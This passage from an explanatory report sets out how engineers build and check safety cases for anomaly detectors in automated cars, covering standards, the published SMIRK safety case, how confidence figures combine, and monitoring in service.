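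The rules call the state the car should reach after a fallback a "mitigated risk condition". They specify when the car must reach it but not how, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The proposed guidance expects the car to end up fully stopped with the parking brake on. It gives stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible examples. Some of these are much more dangerous than others, so the safety case also has to justify the choice among them.

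In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule covers automated driving. NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance on July 31, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, remote assistance and work zones among the guidance's possible chapters.

### What the industry standards add

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any broken part, sets out a process for finding dangerous scenarios. Engineers first test known hazardous scenarios. They then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the design and start again. The company sets its own risk limit, which may be a number, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour.

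This standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including errors in their outputs. It requires an argument that the component is safe enough for its role.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes it as a set of good practices with prompts such as "Have you considered this?". Engineers who follow UL 4600 are also expected to work out how each change to the system affects the safety argument. For an anomaly detector, that includes every update to the driving model.

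### An argument for one detector

The running example can be turned into a small argument. Its top claim is that, within the operational design domain, failures of the driving model, false alarms and attacks together cause at most 6 harmful events per million hours. The claim holds only while attackers make fewer than one attempt per 2,000 hours. All the evidence in the table is hypothetical.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
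|---|---|---|---|
| Misses: the detector misses at most 36% of failures of known kinds | 60 misses in 200 recorded failures, which gives an upper limit of 36% at 95% confidence | The driving model has changed since the test | Repeat the test for each version before release |
| Context: at most 5% of future failures are of a kind nobody has recorded | Four of the 200 failures were the only example of their kind, an estimate of 2% | The team grouped different scenes as one kind | A second team groups them separately, and the claim must hold for the higher estimate |
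| False alarms: at most one per 100 hours, of which at most 1 in 10,000 causes harm | 30,000 false alarms in 3 million hours without a harmful crash | Most of them happened on quiet roads | Count stops on motorways separately and set a stricter limit there |
| Attack: printed objects defeat both systems in at most 1% of attempts | 299 independent red-team attempts, all failures | The red team might have failed against any detector | The same team beats a detector known to be weak |

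The sub-claims on misses and context combine into one miss rate. If the detector misses every failure of an unseen kind, it misses at most

0.95 × 36% + 5% = 39.2%

of all failures, or about 40%. The driving model fails 50 times in a million hours, and a fifth of the missed failures cause harm, so these failures cause at most 4 harmful events. False alarms add 1. Attacks add at most another 1, since each attempt has a 1% chance of defeating both systems and a 20% chance of then causing harm. Without the detector, the driving model's failures alone would cause 10.

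Each answer to a defeater needs its own evidence. Repeating the miss test for a new software version means collecting 200 failures, which takes 4 million hours of driving in this example. The engineers would therefore have to use simulation for most updates, and the safety case would then need a claim that the simulator is realistic enough. The fragment also depends on the fallback always working, which a complete safety case would have to support separately.

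Some defeaters have no complete answer. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) allow engineers to accept such a defeater only if they can show that the risk it poses is negligible. This is hard to show for the possibility that both teams overlooked the same kind of scene.

The split between misses and false alarms appears in other safety cases too. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that follow spoken or written instructions, and argues separately that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones. A car that refused every instruction would satisfy only the first claim, just as a detector that always raised an alarm would have no misses.

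### SMIRK, a published safety case with an anomaly detector

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulated car with a human driver. When the radar indicates a collision within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder computes a reconstruction error for that part of the image. SMIRK brakes only if the error is below a threshold and the detection satisfies simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.

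An alarm from this detector therefore prevents braking. Borg and colleagues chose this design to stop "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but they judged that the driver could still brake in that case and would have almost no chance of counteracting sudden braking by the car. However, a false alarm from the anomaly detector can make SMIRK ignore a real pedestrian.

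The operational design domain was deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian had to be upright, so the safety case would not cover the person lying in the parking lot at Clausthal. Even for this small domain, AMLAS, the method the team followed, required 34 items of documentation and evidence.

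Engineers from another company, who had not helped develop the network, tested it on 208,884 new images. The table gives the four main requirements and the results as Borg and colleagues calculated them.

| Requirement | Without the anomaly detector | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
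| False detections per image within 80 m: at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses: at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK meets all four requirements with the anomaly detector but fails the one on false detections without it, so the safety case depends on the detector. Within 80 metres, the detector reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or about nine extra misses for each false detection removed.

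This trade-off passes because the limit on misses is so loose. Counting images also doesn't measure how many dangerous events occur. Some "false detections" were real pedestrians whose position the network had outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right. Missing a pedestrian in one image need not prevent braking either, if the network finds the pedestrian in the next. However, once SMIRK rejects an object as abnormal, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, so a single false alarm can prevent braking for that pedestrian.

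The requirement on sequences originally said that 99% of them must have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of the sequences failed, so SMIRK meets the looser limit but not the original one.

The test images showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training images. In the published results for men, women and children, the construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, the child for 203 and the woman for 13. The training images contained no work clothes, which may have raised the reconstruction error.

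All the extra misses happened within 50 metres. If about a third of the images at that range showed the construction worker, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of them, which is above the 7% limit even though the overall figure is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, who were the hardest for the network to detect before they added the anomaly detector. A separate check for the construction worker would have exposed a defeater to the claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance. This defeater would be serious for a car on a real road, because people in work clothes often stand in or beside traffic.

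Borg and colleagues then ran the whole system in the simulator. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and SMIRK barely slowed the car. In the other, it slowed the car from 11 to 3 metres per second before the impact. SMIRK never braked in the remaining 13 scenarios, which had simple shapes instead of pedestrians. Borg and colleagues also got successful results when they repeated all the scenarios with slightly altered speeds and distances.

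The 26 runs with shapes, including repeats, are weak evidence about ghost braking. Even if they had been a random sample, no braking in 26 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. The shapes were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, which are far less like pedestrians than deer or statues are. Borg and colleagues identify the lack of variety in such examples as a particular limitation of simulated data.

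The detector also could not reliably distinguish shapes from pedestrians at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. It had originally analysed the whole image, which helped it detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a single shape changed the error too little because the error was averaged over all pixels, as described earlier. Analysing only the area around the detected object solved this problem but made the detector less suited to detecting that the car has left its operational design domain.

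SMIRK shows that engineers can connect a detector's measured rates to explicit requirements and publish all the reasoning for others to check. Its results support a safety claim only for the simulator and the small domain in which the team tested it. The limits also depend on the setting. A 7% limit on misses may be defensible when an attentive driver can brake, but it is harder to defend for a robotaxi, which has no such driver.

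### When people trust the monitor too much

Even when a person is watching, the safety case needs evidence about how the detector changes that person's behaviour. A structured argument from 2025–26 for AI monitoring of the telemetry that a space robotic arm sends to its operators lists over-trust as a hazard. Operators who rely on the monitor may stop looking for faults themselves.

Suppose, for example, that operators working alone notice 60% of faults, and a new monitor catches 90%. If the operators stay as alert as before and notice 60% of the faults that the monitor misses, only 4% of faults escape both. If they come to trust the monitor and notice only 10% of those faults, 9% escape. That is still far below the 40% that operators miss on their own, but it is more than twice the 4% assumed in the argument.

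This cannot show up in the monitor's own test results, because the monitor performs equally well in both cases. Engineers would have to test the operators and the monitor together, including on faults that the monitor misses. The same defeater applies to SMIRK's hazard rating, because a driver who expects the car to brake may react later than one who does not.

### Combining two claims held at 95%

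Suppose the assessors are 95% confident in each of the two sub-claims, on misses and on false alarms. Confidence here means the probability they assign to a claim being true. It differs from the rates inside the claims. For example, an assessor can be 95% confident that a detector misses at most 36% of failures. The doubt is 1 minus the confidence, or 5% for each sub-claim.

The top claim needs both sub-claims to be true. The probability of that is

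P(both true) = P(first true) × P(second true, given that the first is true)

If the doubts are independent, the second factor is still 95%, and the confidence in the pair is 90.25%. But both sub-claims may depend on the same assumption, for example that the recorded drives represent the roads where the cars will operate. If that assumption is the only source of doubt, the sub-claims are either both true or both false, and the confidence in the pair is 95%. The confidence is lowest, at 90%, when the two sub-claims are never false together, because the two 5% doubts then add up to 10%.

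The effect is much larger when either of two pieces of evidence would be enough on its own. Suppose a road test and a simulation each support the same claim about misses with 95% confidence, and the claim fails only if both are misleading. The table compares the two situations.

| Relation between the doubts | Both sub-claims must be true | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 90% | 100% |
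| Independent | 90.25% | 99.75% |
| Always wrong together | 95% | 95% |

In the last column, assuming independence reduces the doubt from 5% to 0.25%. If the simulator was built from the same recordings as the road test, most of that reduction may not be real. Correlated failures cause the same problem when engineers multiply the failure rates of the driving model and the detector, but here the doubts are about the evidence.

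Adding up doubts is the safe choice when nobody knows how they are related, because it gives the lowest confidence compatible with the figures. But it soon becomes useless in a long argument. With 34 necessary claims (the number of items in SMIRK's documentation) at 95% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 17%. Adding the doubts gives 170%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations but no longer do so for general use, because the resulting confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument.

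The first step in their new method is to determine why an argument has several sub-claims. Some sub-claims cover different circumstances, while others support the same conclusion in different ways. In the second case, confidence can rise from one level of the argument to the next.

### Should confidence be a number at all?

Bloomfield and Rushby allow these calculations only after assessors have established that the argument is logically sound, then found and resolved any defeaters. For instance, if the engineers tested the detector with an old version of the driving model, their evidence concerns a different system. They need to repair the argument before calculating confidence, instead of simply lowering their confidence from 95% to 90%.

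Once the argument has passed those checks, a figure can show where more work would help. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, a test result first supports a claim about what the engineers measured, such as "the detector missed 60 of 200 recorded failures". A further step leads to a useful claim, such as "it misses at most 36% of failures of known kinds on the road". This step depends on a side-claim that the recorded failures represent those on the road:

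confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim, given the measurement) × confidence in the side-claim

If the assessors put these at 95% and 80%, their product is 76%. More tests of the same kind might raise the first factor to 99%, which would bring the product to 79%. Better evidence that the recordings are representative might instead raise the second to 90%, which would bring it to about 86%. The engineers should therefore work on the choice of recordings before they enlarge the test.

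Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a way to judge whether evidence separates a true claim from a false one. For a claim C and evidence E, one measure is

log [P(E, if C is true) / P(E, if C is false)]

A value near zero means the evidence is almost equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In the earlier red-team example, a failed campaign by the skilled team scores ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 as evidence that a detector is strong, while one by the unskilled team scores only ln(0.9 / 0.85) = 0.06.

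Graydon and Holloway, the best-known critics of such figures, found that proposed methods for quantifying confidence can give implausible results, and they warn of false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids those particular counterexamples. They concede that numbers can do harm, citing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates can also mislead. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

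The inputs to the formula are still judgements, so a sound formula does not settle the dispute. Nobody has a record of how often assessors are right when they are 80% confident that recordings represent the road. If another assessor chose 50%, confidence in the useful claim would fall from 76% to 48%. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025) found the numbers hard to justify but the exercise useful. For an anomaly detector, the most defensible use of these numbers is to compare parts of the argument and expose such disagreements. A single figure for the top claim would have little meaning without the judgements behind it.

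A safety case has to consider how bad things could be if its claim is false, as well as how likely the claim is to be true, so even a justified confidence figure is not a measure of risk. Suppose the assessors are 90% confident that the car causes at most 6 harmful events per million hours. If the rate would be 10 when that claim is false, the expected rate is at most 6.4. If it would be 100, the expected rate could be as high as 15.4.

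### How monitoring in service can overturn a claim

Confidence before launch rests partly on judgement, so UL 4600 requires a plan for checking the claims afterwards. Engineers attach a safety performance indicator to a claim, which is a measurement with a limit that, if exceeded, suggests the claim may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, from leading ones, such as the rate of perception failures. Lagging indicators measure harm directly but need a lot of driving. Leading indicators respond sooner, but engineers have to keep checking that they predict harm.

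The fleet of 2,400 cars in the running example drives a total of 24,000 hours a day. At the claimed limit of one false alarm per 100 hours, it would average 240 false alarms a day. If the alarms were independent, a day with 300 or more would occur about once in 10,000 days. But a single storm could cause many alarms at once, so the engineers should look at the cause before they reject the claim. If the high rate continues, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

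A claim about misses takes longer to check. The driving model in this fleet fails about 36 times a month. Suppose the engineers find all these failures by reviewing recordings, without relying on the detector's alarms, and the detector missed 22 of them. If the true miss rate were 40%, the chance of 22 or more misses would be below 1%, so one month would be enough to cast serious doubt on the claim. If the review finds only some of the failures, or mostly the obvious ones, the indicator is slower and may be biased.

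The reports that the UN rules require may not supply all these indicators. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for the rules' guidance, explains that manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. They do not have to report one that reaches this condition by stopping in an unsafe place. A false alarm that leaves a car standing just beyond a motorway bend could therefore go unreported if nobody hits it. The engineers need to count such stops to test the sub-claim on false alarms, so they have to define an unsafe stop and record each one themselves.

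An indicator protects people only if the company acts when the indicator passes its limit. Wagner and Carlan recommend that the company then find the cause and correct the system or the argument, and consider grounding the fleet in the meantime. Waymo's school bus recall is an example of a claim overturned in service. The corrected version then needs its own evidence.
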